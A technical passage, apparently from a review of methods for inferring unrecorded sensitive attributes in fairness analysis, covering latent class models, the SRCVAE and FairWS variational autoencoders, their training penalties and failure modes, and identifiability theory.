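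One of the paper's simulations gives some evidence of this. Group membership shifted one feature by 2 standard deviations and another by 4, but only the first affected the outcome. Screening selected the first in seven of ten runs, which Lin and Booth count as correct. Yet the second is a better indicator of the group. With known parameters, it identifies the group with 98% accuracy, compared with 86% for the first. The simulation contained only one hidden group, so it couldn't show whether screening would pick the wrong one.

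It is safer to choose the proxies from outside knowledge about S, before looking at Y. Lin and Booth do this for Adult, a dataset of US census records in which the attribute is sex. They use age, marital status and relationship status, following Zhao and colleagues. An analyst who tries several sets of proxies should report the disparity for each set.

### Correlated proxies

The product-multinomial model treats every proxy as independent evidence. If the analyst in the three-proxy example accidentally includes the second proxy twice, the posterior for the pattern (0, 1, 0) rises from 0.81 to 0.90, although the duplicate adds no information.

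That calculation keeps the correct parameters. Refitting the model does more damage, because the classes must account for all the correlation between proxies. The duplicate has a correlation of 1 with the original, while the groups produce correlations of 0.07 to 0.09, so the best-fitting two classes would be the people with a "1" on the duplicated proxy and the people with a "0". Milder dependence also biases the estimated class sizes, response probabilities and memberships, according to *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* (2026).

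Lin and Booth's model for Adult is vulnerable to this problem. It treats marital status and relationship status as independent within each class, but everyone the census lists as a husband or wife is married. The classes could therefore represent married and unmarried people instead of men and women.

A common check is the bivariate residual, which measures how much of the association between two proxies the fitted classes leave unexplained. *Drivers and barriers to integrating shared micromobility with public transport* (2025), a Dutch study of travellers' attitudes, uses the usual significance threshold of 3.84. In a dataset of 100,000 people, a leftover correlation of just 0.007 between two yes-or-no proxies would push the residual past this threshold, so the size of the association is a better guide than its statistical significance.

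The simplest remedy is to drop one of two overlapping proxies or merge them into a single variable with a level for each combination. In the COMPAS data, Lin and Booth kept only one of two versions of the same risk score. Another is to add classes until the dependence disappears. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) gives an example in which two dependent questions double the number of classes required, and warns that this approach tends to overfit. It is also awkward here, because an analyst who wanted two groups would get four and have to decide which to combine. Newer models, such as the one in *Beyond Local Independence* (2026), allow structured dependence within classes.

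For continuous proxies, a full covariance matrix accounts for correlation within classes. Correlations alone then can't identify the classes, so the fit has to rely on the shape of the distribution. Two equally large normal groups with the same spread form a single peak unless their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart, so when proxies are weak, the shape gives little evidence of separate classes.

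### How many classes, and how much data

Analysts who use mixture models for exploration usually fit several values of K and compare them by the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+m\log n,$$

where L is the maximized likelihood, m the number of parameters and n the number of people. Lower is better. In a review of 313 analyses, Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, found that 77% reported it.

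For fairness work, K should normally equal the number of categories in S, because BIC scores how well the model describes the proxies, whether or not the classes correspond to S. BIC is still useful as a warning. If five classes score much better than two when S has two categories, something other than S is affecting the proxies. If one class scores best, the data contain no clear evidence of separate groups.

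The second case can easily arise in the three-proxy example. Moving from one class to two adds four parameters, which raises the BIC penalty by 4 log 500, or about 25 points, in a sample of 500. The fit would improve by about 13 points on average, so BIC would usually select the model with no hidden group. Yet Sorgente and colleagues report that several guides recommend 500 as the minimum sample. With 10,000 people, the number in Lin and Booth's simulation, the fit improves by about 177 points and the penalty rises by 37.

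The amount of data needed grows steeply as the classes become less separated. In *Model Selection and Parameter Estimation for Multidimensional Gaussian Mixture Models*, Liu and Zhang (2026) study normal mixtures with a known common covariance. They prove that when the smallest gap Δ between means is small, no method can reliably tell k classes from k − 1 with fewer people than a constant times Δ^−(4k−4). Halving the gap multiplies this minimum by 16 for two classes and by 256 for three.

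Better proxies can partly make up for a small sample. Wurpts and Geiser (2014), in *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, simulated samples of 100 to 2,000 people with 4 to 12 yes-or-no indicators. Adding indicators and using stronger ones both generally reduced bias. But the weakest indicators they tried had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, which differ more than those of any proxy in the three-proxy example.

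Many guides advise rejecting a solution with a class smaller than 5% of the sample, since such classes are often artefacts. Some protected minorities are smaller than that, so following this rule would leave them out of the model. The guides also warn of the "salsa effect", in which the classes differ only in their level on one underlying scale, like mild, medium and hot salsa. If every proxy rises with income, for instance, the classes may just be richer and poorer people. This warning deserves more attention, as none of the 313 analyses mentioned it.

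### Restarts and checks on the fit

The starting values matter because EM can converge to a local maximum. If both classes start with identical parameters, EM never separates them, since every posterior equals the prior in every round. *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) shows that the requirements on the starting values are milder when the classes are further apart. Weak proxies separate the classes less, so fitting with them takes more restarts.

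In their experiments with normal mixtures, Liu and Zhang begin each start by using the features of K random people as the initial means, drawing the shares at random, and setting Σ to the covariance of the whole sample. They run EM until the average log-likelihood per person improves by less than 0.00001, and keep the best of five starts. Five starts is low for weak proxies. The guides in Sorgente and colleagues' review suggest 50 to 100, or as many as 2,000 for complex models. If only one start in 50 reaches the highest likelihood, the analyst should run more before trusting that solution.

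A model can fit well and still assign people poorly, so the analyst should also measure how decisive the posteriors are. The usual summary is relative entropy:

$$E=1+\frac{1}{n\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{ik}\log a_{ik}.$$

It is 1 when every posterior is 0 or 1, and 0 when every posterior is 1/K. Most guides recommend a value of at least 0.8. With the correct parameters, its value in the three-proxy example is 0.16.

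A score this low indicates that the penalty will act on very uncertain group assignments. A high score is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the classes are distinct from one another. A model that split the Adult records into married and unmarried people could score close to 1 and still predict sex poorly.

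## Fitting a variational autoencoder

If a variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the mixture model, Z can be continuous and can relate to the features in more complex ways. But a Z this flexible can represent almost anything that makes the features vary together, so the analyst has to restrict it with assumptions about which features depend on S.

The two main methods make different assumptions. Grari and colleagues' SRCVAE (Sensitive Retrieval Causal Variational Autoencoder) divides the features according to whether the sensitive attribute S causes them. Zhu and Wang's FairWS (Fair Models Without Sensitive Attributes) has one latent variable for S and another for everything else.

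In both methods, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of a person's Z. The training algorithm then draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and sets z = μ + σε. Because all the randomness is in ε, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result. One encoder handles everyone, which is faster but less accurate than fitting each person's posterior separately, as Madras, Creager and colleagues note in *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (2019).

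### The causal graph behind SRCVAE

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Researchers had combined VAEs with such graphs before SRCVAE, but to infer variables other than S. Madras and colleagues assumed that S was recorded and inferred hidden influences on a decision and its outcome, such as socio-economic status. SRCVAE treats S itself as the hidden influence and infers it.

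The graph divides the features X into X_c, which S does not influence, and X_d, which it does. For the Adult census dataset, with sex as S and income as Y, Grari and colleagues put race, age and native country in X_c, and education, work class, occupation, working hours, marital status and relationship status in X_d. Features in X_c may influence those in X_d, as when age affects marital status, and X_c, X_d and S all influence income.

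SRCVAE then puts a vector Z in the place of S, with arrows from Z to S, X_d and Y. Nothing in a census record causes a person's sex, so the arrow from Z to S is best understood as an assumption that Z contains enough information to determine S. Z is a vector because some causes may be missing from the data. If the dataset had no race column, Z would also capture the influence of race on occupation and income. A vector can represent both race and sex, whereas a single yes-or-no variable would have to blend them.

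### Training the encoder and decoder

The decoder follows the arrows of the graph:

$$p_\theta(x_c,x_d,y\mid z)=p(x_c)\,p_\theta(x_d\mid x_c,z)\,p_\theta(y\mid x_c,x_d,z).$$

The model generates X_d from X_c and Z, and then Y from all three. Z therefore only has to account for what X_c leaves unexplained, such as differences in marital status among people of the same age.

The encoder q_φ(z | x_c, x_d, y) receives every recorded variable, including the label. The ELBO is

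$$\log p(x_c,x_d,y)\ge \log p(x_c)+\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(x_d,y\mid x_c,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x_c,x_d,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where the prior p(z) is standard normal. The term log p(x_c) contains nothing to train, so the 2021 version of the paper could omit it without changing the fit.

Grari and colleagues don't use the KL term in practice. They replace it with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions P and Q through a similarity score k, called a kernel:

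$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,w),$$

with z and z′ drawn independently from P, and w and w′ from Q. With a suitable kernel, such as k(z, w) = exp(−‖z − w‖²/2), it is zero only if P and Q are identical. In SRCVAE, P is the distribution of Z over the whole dataset and Q is the prior.

The KL term compares each person's posterior with the prior, whereas the MMD compares only the pooled distribution with it. Suppose Z has one dimension and there are two equally large groups. The encoder gives everyone a posterior with standard deviation 0.6, with mean 0.8 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 0. A person's group can then be guessed correctly from a draw of Z 91% of the time. The pooled distribution has mean 0 and variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, just like the prior, and with the kernel above its squared MMD from the prior is only 0.003. (Shifting a standard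 normal distribution by one standard deviation gives 0.18.) The KL term is 0.51 for every person, so with that term this encoder is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction by more than 0.51 per person.

Grari and colleagues' main argument for the MMD is that the KL term can be so restrictive that Z becomes uninformative. They say it also tends to overfit. But they don't discuss that, with the MMD, the objective barely penalizes storing information in Z, so nothing in it discourages the encoder from copying what the decoder already receives from X_c. The objective is also no longer a lower bound on the likelihood.

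Fair autoencoders that are given S use the MMD to make the latent variable independent of S. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) includes a one-dimensional example. SRCVAE's MMD does not involve S.

### Keeping Z independent of the unaffected features

In the graph, no arrow connects X_c and Z, so they should be independent. To enforce this, SRCVAE adds a penalty based on the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation:

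$$\mathrm{HGR}(U,V)=\sup_{f,g}\;\rho\big(f(U),g(V)\big),$$

where ρ is the ordinary correlation and f and g range over all functions with positive, finite variance. HGR lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only if the variables are independent. Suppose U takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and V = U². The ordinary correlation between them is 0, even though U determines V. Choosing f(U) = U² and g(V) = V gives a correlation of 1, so the HGR is 1.

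It is impossible to search through all functions, so two neural networks approximate f and g. The algorithm standardizes their outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 within each batch, then adjusts both networks to maximize the average product of the outputs. Networks that are too simple or too briefly trained will miss some of the dependence, making the estimate too low, while very flexible ones can fit chance correlations in a small batch, making it too high.

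With the MMD and HGR terms, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\max_{f,g}\;-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(x_d,y\mid x_c,z)\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{mmd}}\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(q_\phi(z),p(z)\big)+\lambda_{\mathrm{inf}}\,\widehat{\mathrm{HGR}}(x_c,z).$$

Each training iteration has three steps:

1. The encoder produces a Z for every person in the batch.
2. The networks f and g take several steps that increase the estimated HGR between X_c and Z.
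3. The encoder and decoder take one step that reduces the whole objective, including that estimate.

Taking several steps for f and g makes the estimate more accurate and, according to Grari and colleagues, the training far more stable.

The formula above differs from the published one. Both versions of the paper put the MMD term inside the expectation that has the minus sign, and minimizing that formula would drive Z away from the prior. The paper's text describes the term as reducing the distance, so this is almost certainly a typo. An implementation needs a plus sign on the MMD term.

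On Adult, the HGR penalty reduced the estimated HGR between X_c and Z from 81.7% (λ_inf = 0) to 22.6% (λ_inf = 0.2). The value without the penalty was high even though the decoder already had X_c. The switch from KL to MMD may be part of the reason, since it removed the KL term's penalty on storing the same information twice. Grari and colleagues also plotted Z with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping similar points close together. Men and women overlapped heavily without the HGR penalty and were much more clearly separated with it.

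This is encouraging, but the evidence for the separation is a t-SNE plot, which can exaggerate clusters. Adult is also an easy case, because its relationship column lists many people as husbands or wives, which indicates their sex. An analyst without S can see the HGR fall but cannot colour the plot by sex to check whether the groups have separated.

### Separate latent variables in FairWS

Zhu and Wang divide the features differently. X_r contains the proxies, which they call relevant features, and X_o contains all other features. Two latent vectors generate the data. One represents the attribute, and the other represents everything else about the person. They call these a and z, but to keep the notation consistent, Z here remains the attribute latent and U denotes the other. The joint distribution is

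$$p(z)\,p(u)\,p(x_r\mid z,u)\,p(x_o\mid u)\,p(y\mid z,u).$$

The vectors Z and U both influence the proxies and the label, but only U influences the other features. Marital status, for example, may depend on someone's sex and on many other things. The model is supposed to capture the influence of sex in Z and the other influences in U.

The analyst maximizes a weighted version of the ELBO:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_r,x_o,y\mid z,u)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(u\mid x_r,x_o,y)\,\|\,p(u)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x_r,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

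The KL term restricts Z more strongly as the weight β increases. Zhu and Wang call the weighted objective a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but it can exceed the log-likelihood when β is below 1, as it is in all the settings they recommend.

The paper's printed formulas mistakenly omit the logarithm in the reconstruction term and, more seriously, give two different inputs for the attribute encoder. The encoder's definition and the instruction for sampling from it after training use the non-proxy features and the label, but the KL term uses the proxies and the label. Only the second version makes sense, because in this model the proxies are the features that Z helps to generate.

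Even that version is an approximation, because the exact posterior of Z under the model depends on all the features. If X_o shows that someone is a student, this may be enough to explain why they are unmarried, so their marital status reveals less about Z. An encoder that does not take X_o as input cannot make this adjustment.

### The mutual-information penalty

Nothing in the weighted ELBO prevents Z and U from storing the same information. Zhu and Wang therefore add a penalty on their mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. They estimate it with a neural network D that takes a pair (z, u) and outputs a number:

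$$I(Z;U)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p(z,u)}\big[D(z,u)\big]-\log\mathbb{E}_{p(z)p(u)}\big[e^{D(z,u)}\big].$$

The first expectation uses pairs from the same person, and the second uses mismatched pairs, made by shuffling U among the people in a batch. If D learns to give the real pairs higher scores, the variables must be related.

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information for any D, but it is close to the true value only if D is good. Suppose Z and U are binary, with both values equally likely, and always agree. Their mutual information is log 2, or 0.69. A network that outputs 0 for every pair gives an estimate of 0. One that outputs 1 for matching values and 0 otherwise gives 1 − log((e + 1)/2), or 0.38. Training must therefore maximize the estimate over D while minimizing it over the encoder, as SRCVAE does with the HGR. The printed objective includes only the minimization,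 although the text describes training D.

The penalty had little effect on how well FairWS recovered the attribute. Zhu and Wang measured recovery by fitting a two-class normal mixture to everyone's Z and comparing the classes with the true groups. Adding the penalty raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.77 on Adult and lowered it from 0.73 to 0.71 on Credit Defaulter, a dataset of 30,000 people.

### Proxies that are not columns

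FairWS can use proxies other than lists of numbers, such as text or links between people. In Credit Defaulter, the proxies are links between people with similar purchase and payment records, and the attribute is age. The method relies on people of similar age having similar links. In Animate, a dataset of 12,772 users of an anime website, the proxy is the text of users' reviews. The attribute is whether a user's average score for their favourite titles exceeds 8. This isn't a protected characteristic, so the result shows only that text can reveal a hidden trait.

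Links and text first have to become vectors. In the predictor, Zhu and Wang use a graph convolutional network for links, which combines each person's data with that of their neighbours, and a convolutional network for text. Being able to use links and text as proxies is useful because methods that penalize each proxy separately, such as FairRF, need the proxies to be meaningful numbers. But a review reveals taste, education and mood as well as any protected attribute, so Z can capture much more by mistake.

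### How the assumptions differ on Adult

With sex as S, the two methods disagree about most of the features in Adult:

| Feature | SRCVAE | FairWS |
|---|---|---|
| Race, native country | Not influenced by sex | Not a proxy |
| Age | Not influenced by sex | Proxy |
| Marital status, relationship status | Influenced by sex | Proxy |
| Education, occupation, work class, hours | Influenced by sex | Not a proxy |

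Sex does not cause age, so SRCVAE's treatment of age is causally correct. Sex and age could still be correlated in a dataset of workers, for example if women and men leave work at different ages. Forcing Z to be independent of X_c would then prevent Z from matching sex perfectly. The bound given earlier for FairRF also applies here. If some function of X_c has a correlation ρ with S, no function of Z can have a correlation above √(1 − ρ²) with S. For ρ = 0.1 the limit is 0.995, so a small age difference between the sexes does little harm.

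Using age as a proxy seems riskier. Older people are more likely to be married, so age, marital status and relationship status vary together for reasons unrelated to sex. FairWS could therefore encode people's stage of life in Z. The AUC of 0.76 means that Z contains a good deal of information about sex, but Zhu and Wang don't report how closely Z followed age.

FairWS's treatment of occupation and education creates a different problem. Suppose sex influences both occupation and marital status. In FairWS only U can influence occupation, so U has to contain information about sex to explain why occupation and marital status are related. U also helps to generate marital status, which leaves less for Z to explain, and the mutual-information term penalizes overlap between Z and U. Z can therefore end up with less information about S when a feature that depends on S is missing from the proxy list.

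Both papers tested what happens when the feature lists are wrong. Zhu and Wang replaced one of their three proxies on Adult with an irrelevant feature, and the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Three randomly chosen features gave 0.67, about the same as the best single proxy. The choice of proxies evidently matters, but it's a little surprising that random ones do this well, possibly because many columns in Adult depend on sex.

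Grari and colleagues tried eight changes to their graph, such as deleting race, exchanging race with education, and moving age into X_d. They evaluated the final predictors, not Z itself, and found that every version did at least about as well as the best competing method. They recommend putting a feature in X_d when its placement is uncertain. Wrongly placing a feature in X_c can remove information about S from Z, which makes the predictor less fair. The opposite mistake adds irrelevant information to Z, but making the predictor independent of that information usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The advice is sensible, but following it for every feature would leave X_c empty and remove the only restriction on what Z represents.

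### Posterior collapse and the choice of β

In posterior collapse, the posterior over Z equals the prior for every person, so Z carries no information about them. Any predictor is then independent of Z, so the fairness penalty has no effect.

Weak proxies make collapse likely. In the three-proxy example of the previous section, even the true two-group model improves the average log-likelihood by less than 0.01 per person over a model with no hidden variable. If the error in the encoder's approximation lowers the ELBO by more than this gain, the ELBO is higher when Z carries no information.

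*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, 2023) proves that the posterior collapses if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable, meaning that every value of Z makes the data equally probable under the fitted model. Neural networks and approximate inference are therefore not the root cause, and collapse also occurs in a mixture model whose classes have identical parameters. The paper proposes decoders built from invertible functions, which ensure that different values of Z have different effects on the data. This prevents collapse, but it can't ensure that Z represents S.

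In FairWS, collapse depends on β. Zhu and Wang tried eight values from 0.001 to 5. Recovery of the attribute improved as β rose from 0.001 to 0.01, stayed roughly level up to about 0.5, and fell to chance (an AUC of 0.5) when β was above 1.

The failure when β is above 1 probably comes from the model's structure. Both Z and U can generate the proxies and the label, but the objective multiplies the penalty for storing information in Z by β, while the penalty for U has a weight of 1. Information that concerns only the proxies and the label therefore incurs a smaller penalty in Z when β is below 1, and in U when β is above 1. Since U can do everything that Z can, the best solution for β above 1 leaves Z empty. A very small β lets Z fill up with personal details unrelated to the attribute.

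Zhu and Wang needed the true groups to plot this curve, so an analyst without S cannot repeat the search. Their usual setting of 0.01 is a reasonable default. The analyst can still detect collapse by computing the average KL term for each coordinate of Z. A value near zero means that the coordinate carries almost no information about the input. In SRCVAE, which has no KL term, the sign of collapse is that the encoder gives everyone nearly the same mean and standard deviation.

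### The size and form of Z

A very small Z can encode only whatever explains the most variation in the data. In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a VAE with a two-dimensional Z on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which 99.5% of the images have a background colour that matches the digit. When they gave the model images with the "wrong" colour, most reconstructions showed the wrong digit because Z had encoded the colour instead of the shape.

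Do and colleagues wanted this because they meant to use Z to correct for the misleading colours. The approach worked well on this dataset only when Z had few dimensions (fewer than ten, for example) and the KL term had a weight of about 1. They attribute the success to colour being easy to capture and accounting for most of the information in each image. Sex or ethnicity rarely accounts for most of the information in a credit or employment record, so a two-dimensional Z fitted to such records without restrictions would more likely capture age or wealth.

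Grari and colleagues compared one, three and five dimensions for Z and chose five for Adult and three for Default, a dataset of credit-card customers. At every level of fairness, the resulting predictors were more accurate than those with a one-dimensional Z. They suggest that reducing dependence in a larger space helps the predictor generalize to new people. However, they used the true groups to measure fairness, so an analyst without S cannot choose the number of dimensions this way either. If collapse is not a problem, a few dimensions seem safer than one, because Z is more likely to capture S.

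The analyst could also make Z discrete, as Lin and Booth do with their mixture classes. A discrete Z gives each person a probability of belonging to each group, which is easy to inspect and compare with census figures. A continuous Z gives each person only a position in the latent space, so the analyst has to cluster the positions to get groups. The standard normal prior makes this harder because its single peak favours a Z without clear clusters.

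Do and colleagues wanted to weight each image by the inverse of its probability density, but densities become extremely small as the number of dimensions grows, which makes the weights extremely large. They suggest discrete codes because probabilities over a fixed list of codes avoid this problem. With only two codes, however, anything else that leaks into Z has to share those codes with S, which is why Grari and colleagues chose a vector.

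### Whether the encoder should see the label

SRCVAE and FairWS both let the encoder use the label Y, which helps to infer group membership if the groups have different outcomes. In an earlier example, an applicant's district gave a(x) = 0.56. Suppose that 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 repay, and that repayment is unrelated to district within each group. Learning that the applicant repaid lowers the probability of group 1 to 0.46, and learning that they defaulted raises it to 0.66.

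Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *fairGNN-WOD*, object that it is unethical to infer someone's race from a bank's decision about their loan, and warn that doing so can build existing bias into the inferred groups. Their encoder leaves out Y. Because the remaining features still contain information about Y, they also add an HGR penalty to make Z independent of Y. In their experiments on three datasets of linked people, removing this protection made the final predictions less fair.

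The label Y also poses a technical risk, because the SRCVAE decoder has to reconstruct it and the features never predict it perfectly. The easiest way to supply the missing information is to copy Y into Z, which the MMD term barely penalizes. Demographic parity would then require the predictor to be independent of a variable that contains the label it is meant to predict. Equalized odds is less vulnerable because it compares people with the same label.

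Requiring Z to be completely independent of Y is too strict, because S and Y are usually correlated when fairness is a concern. The correlation between Z and S is then again limited to √(1 − ρ²). In the lending example, the correlation between group and repayment is 0.2, so a Z that is independent of repayment can still have a correlation of up to 0.98 with the group. For such modest differences, the penalty of Wang, Liu and colleagues lowers the limit only slightly and removes a real danger. It would lower the limit more where outcomes differ sharply between groups.

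### Other successors from 2025 and 2026

Zichong Wang, Wenbin Zhang and their co-authors, who also wrote *fairGNN-WOD*, did much of the recent work, which extends these methods to networks of linked people. A link can itself be a proxy, since friends often resemble each other.

*Towards Fair Graph Learning without Demographic Information* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate latent variables for information related to the group and information related to the label. Its aim is similar to FairWS's, but the second variable has the narrower role of representing the label.

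Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information*, combine ideas from both earlier methods in FGLISA. Like SRCVAE, it divides the features according to whether S influences them. Like FairWS, it has one latent variable for the attribute and another for everything else, but it separates them with an HGR penalty instead of mutual information. Wang, Yang and colleagues draw no direct arrow from S to Y in their causal graph, reasoning that a hiring decision, for example, should not depend directly on sex. Zhu and Wang include the arrow, arguing that the data would contain no bias without it. Their argument is too strong, since S can also affect Y through education or occupation. But leaving out the arrow is just as questionable when the labels are past human decisions, which may have depended directly on S.

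FGLISA also requires S for a small share of people, and its decoder must reproduce those known values from the attribute latent. SRCVAE and FairWS have no term for this, so their link between Z and S depends entirely on how the analyst divided the features.

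## What the data can and cannot reveal about the group

Suppose a lender records one yes-or-no feature X, which equals 1 for half of its applicants, and approves exactly those applicants. The hidden group S might be identical to X. The lender then approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, so the parity gap is 1. S might instead be a coin toss unrelated to X, which makes the gap 0. The recorded data would be the same in both cases, and any gap between 0 and 1 is also possible. Data on more applicants would not help, because even the exact distribution of X does not determine the gap.

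Methods for filling in missing data do not avoid this problem. *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (Xie, Xue and Wang, 2026) proves that the full distribution of incomplete data can be recovered under certain conditions, one of which is that everyone had some minimum chance, above zero, of a complete record. This condition fails when nobody's S is recorded, because no record is then complete.

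A latent-variable model can infer group membership only by adding assumptions, such as that several proxies are independent within each group. The model is identifiable if those assumptions and the distribution of the recorded data together leave only one possible answer.

### Definitions of identifiability

A model with parameters θ implies a distribution P_θ for the recorded data. The model is strictly identifiable if different parameters always imply different distributions:

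$$P_\theta=P_{\theta'}\;\Longrightarrow\;\theta=\theta'.$$

No mixture model with two or more classes meets this definition of identifiability, because renumbering the classes changes the parameters but not the distribution. A model is identifiable up to label swapping if renumbering is the only way to change the parameters without changing the distribution.

Even identifiability up to label swapping fails at special parameter values. For example, if both classes have the same distribution of features, any class shares fit equally well. A model is generically identifiable if these exceptions have measure zero, so that parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of being an exception. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, argue that generic identifiability up to label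 swapping is usually enough for data analysis.

Local identifiability is weaker still and requires only that no nearby parameters imply the same distribution. An analyst can test it by computing the derivative of each predicted probability with respect to each parameter at the fitted values. If the matrix of these derivatives has full column rank, the parameters are locally identifiable. This test, which is due to the statistician Leo Goodman, cannot rule out a second solution further away, as *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021) points out. Refitting the model from many different starting values may find one.

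### Counting equations and unknowns

Lin and Booth give a quick check for categorical proxies. With K classes and D proxies, where proxy d has M_d levels, the mixture has

$$(K-1)+K\sum_{d=1}^{D}(M_d-1)$$

unknown parameters. The joint distribution of the proxies supplies

$$\prod_{d=1}^{D}M_d-1$$

equations. If there are more unknowns than equations, the model is not identifiable.

| Groups | Proxies | Unknowns | Equations | Passes the count | Generically identifiable |
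|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One binary | 3 | 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Two binary | 5 | 3 | No | No |
| 2 | Two with three levels | 9 | 8 | No | No |
| 2 | Two with four levels | 13 | 15 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Three binary | 7 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Four binary | 14 | 15 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Five binary | 17 | 31 | Yes | Yes |

For two groups, three binary proxies therefore pass the count, as do two proxies with the same number of levels if each has at least four. Lin and Booth stress that passing the count is necessary but not sufficient, and two cases in the table pass it and still fail.

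The two-proxy case fails however many levels the proxies have. The joint distribution of two proxies is a table, which one can write as a matrix product P = ABᵀ. Column k of A holds the first proxy's distribution in class k, multiplied by the class share, and column k of B holds the second proxy's distribution. For any invertible K × K matrix Q,

$$P=AB^\top=(AQ)(Q^{-1}B^\top).$$

AQ and Q⁻¹Bᵀ describe a different set of classes with the same table, as long as no entry becomes negative. Q has K² entries, and the requirement that each class's probabilities sum to one fixes K of them. That leaves K(K − 1) free, or two when there are two groups. Some of the 15 equations in the four-level case are redundant, which cannot be detected by counting them.

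In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data*, Fienberg, Rinaldo and colleagues (2007) reach the same number by a geometric argument. They also work through an example in which two proxies with four levels each classify 40 people. The resulting table has four people in each diagonal cell and two in every other cell. One of the best-fitting two-class models predicts three people in each cell where both proxies have level 1 or 2, or both have level 3 or 4, and two people in every other cell.

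Suppose a lender approves applicants whose first proxy has level 1 or 2. These are two of the ways to produce the expected table:

- The classes are the two halves of the first proxy (levels 1–2 and levels 3–4). The lender approves all of one class and none of the other, so the parity gap is 1.
- The classes are the two halves of the second proxy. The lender approves 60% of one class and 40% of the other, so the gap is 0.2.

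Both solutions fit equally well, and so do solutions with every gap in between. EM would return one of them, depending on where it started, and the analyst couldn't tell from the output that others fit equally well without comparing several starts or testing local identifiability.

### What a third proxy adds

With three binary proxies, one can solve for the parameters by hand. Let p be the share of class 1, and let d_j be the difference between the classes in the probability of a "1" on proxy j. Because the proxies are independent within each class, their covariances in the whole population are

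$$c_{ij}=p(1-p)\,d_i d_j .$$

Combining the three covariances isolates one proxy:

$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}=p(1-p)\,d_1^2 .$$

The share p comes from the average product of all three proxies' deviations from their means, t:

$$\frac{t^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}=\frac{(1-2p)^2}{p(1-p)} .$$

This equation has two solutions, p and 1 − p, which correspond to the two ways of numbering the classes.

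In the three-proxy example from the section on mixture models, the covariances are −0.015, 0.015 and −0.0225, and t is zero. The second equation gives p = 0.5. The first gives 0.01 = 0.25 × d₁², so |d₁| = 0.2, which matches the difference between the true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4.

The calculation fails if any proxy is unrelated to the group. If d₃ = 0, both c₁₃ and c₂₃ are zero, the ratio becomes 0/0, and the analyst has only two informative proxies. Generic identifiability allows such exceptions. Exact zeros are unlikely in practice, but weak proxies have covariances close to zero. With 1,000 people, the standard error of each covariance in the example is about 0.007, so the two smaller covariances are only about twice their standard errors, and the formula divides one noisy number by another.

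Joseph Kruskal's theorem on three-way tables covers the general case, and Allman and colleagues show how to apply it to mixture models. For each of three proxies, list the K class distributions as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's Kruskal rank I_j is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent. The parameters are identifiable up to label swapping if

$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2K+2 .$$

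For two groups, the right-hand side is 6 and each rank is at most 2, so each of the three proxies must have a distribution that differs between the groups.

When there are more than three proxies, Allman and colleagues combine them into three bundles and treat each bundle as one proxy with many levels. They conclude that 2⌈log₂K⌉ + 1 binary proxies are enough for K groups, which is three proxies for two groups, five for three or four groups, and seven for five to eight groups. Many classifications of ethnicity have five to eight groups. Four binary proxies are too few for three groups. Goodman found that this model's 14 parameters can produce only a 13-dimensional set of distributions, so a curve of solutions fits any one of them.

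Allman and colleagues extend the result to continuous proxies. They show that three proxies are enough under a mild condition, whatever the shape of their distributions. This is a more secure basis than the normal mixture, which is identifiable from a single continuous proxy only because it assumes that the proxy is normally distributed within each class. If incomes are skewed, for example, two normal classes will usually fit better than one even when there are no groups.

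These theorems assume that the analyst knows the number of classes and that the proxies are independent within each class. They also concern only the parameters. An analyst who knows them exactly may still misclassify many people, as the recovery formulas in the section on mixture models show.

### Why an ordinary VAE is not identifiable

A standard normal distribution in two or more dimensions is unchanged by rotation. Rotating Z and adjusting the decoder to undo the rotation therefore leaves the generated data exactly the same, but gives each person a different Z. In one version, the first coordinate might represent sex and the second wealth, while in another each coordinate might blend the two.

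*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that with a fully flexible decoder, any prior that is the same for everyone, normal or not, leaves the model unidentifiable. Training can therefore match the distribution of the features and still give a meaningless posterior for Z.

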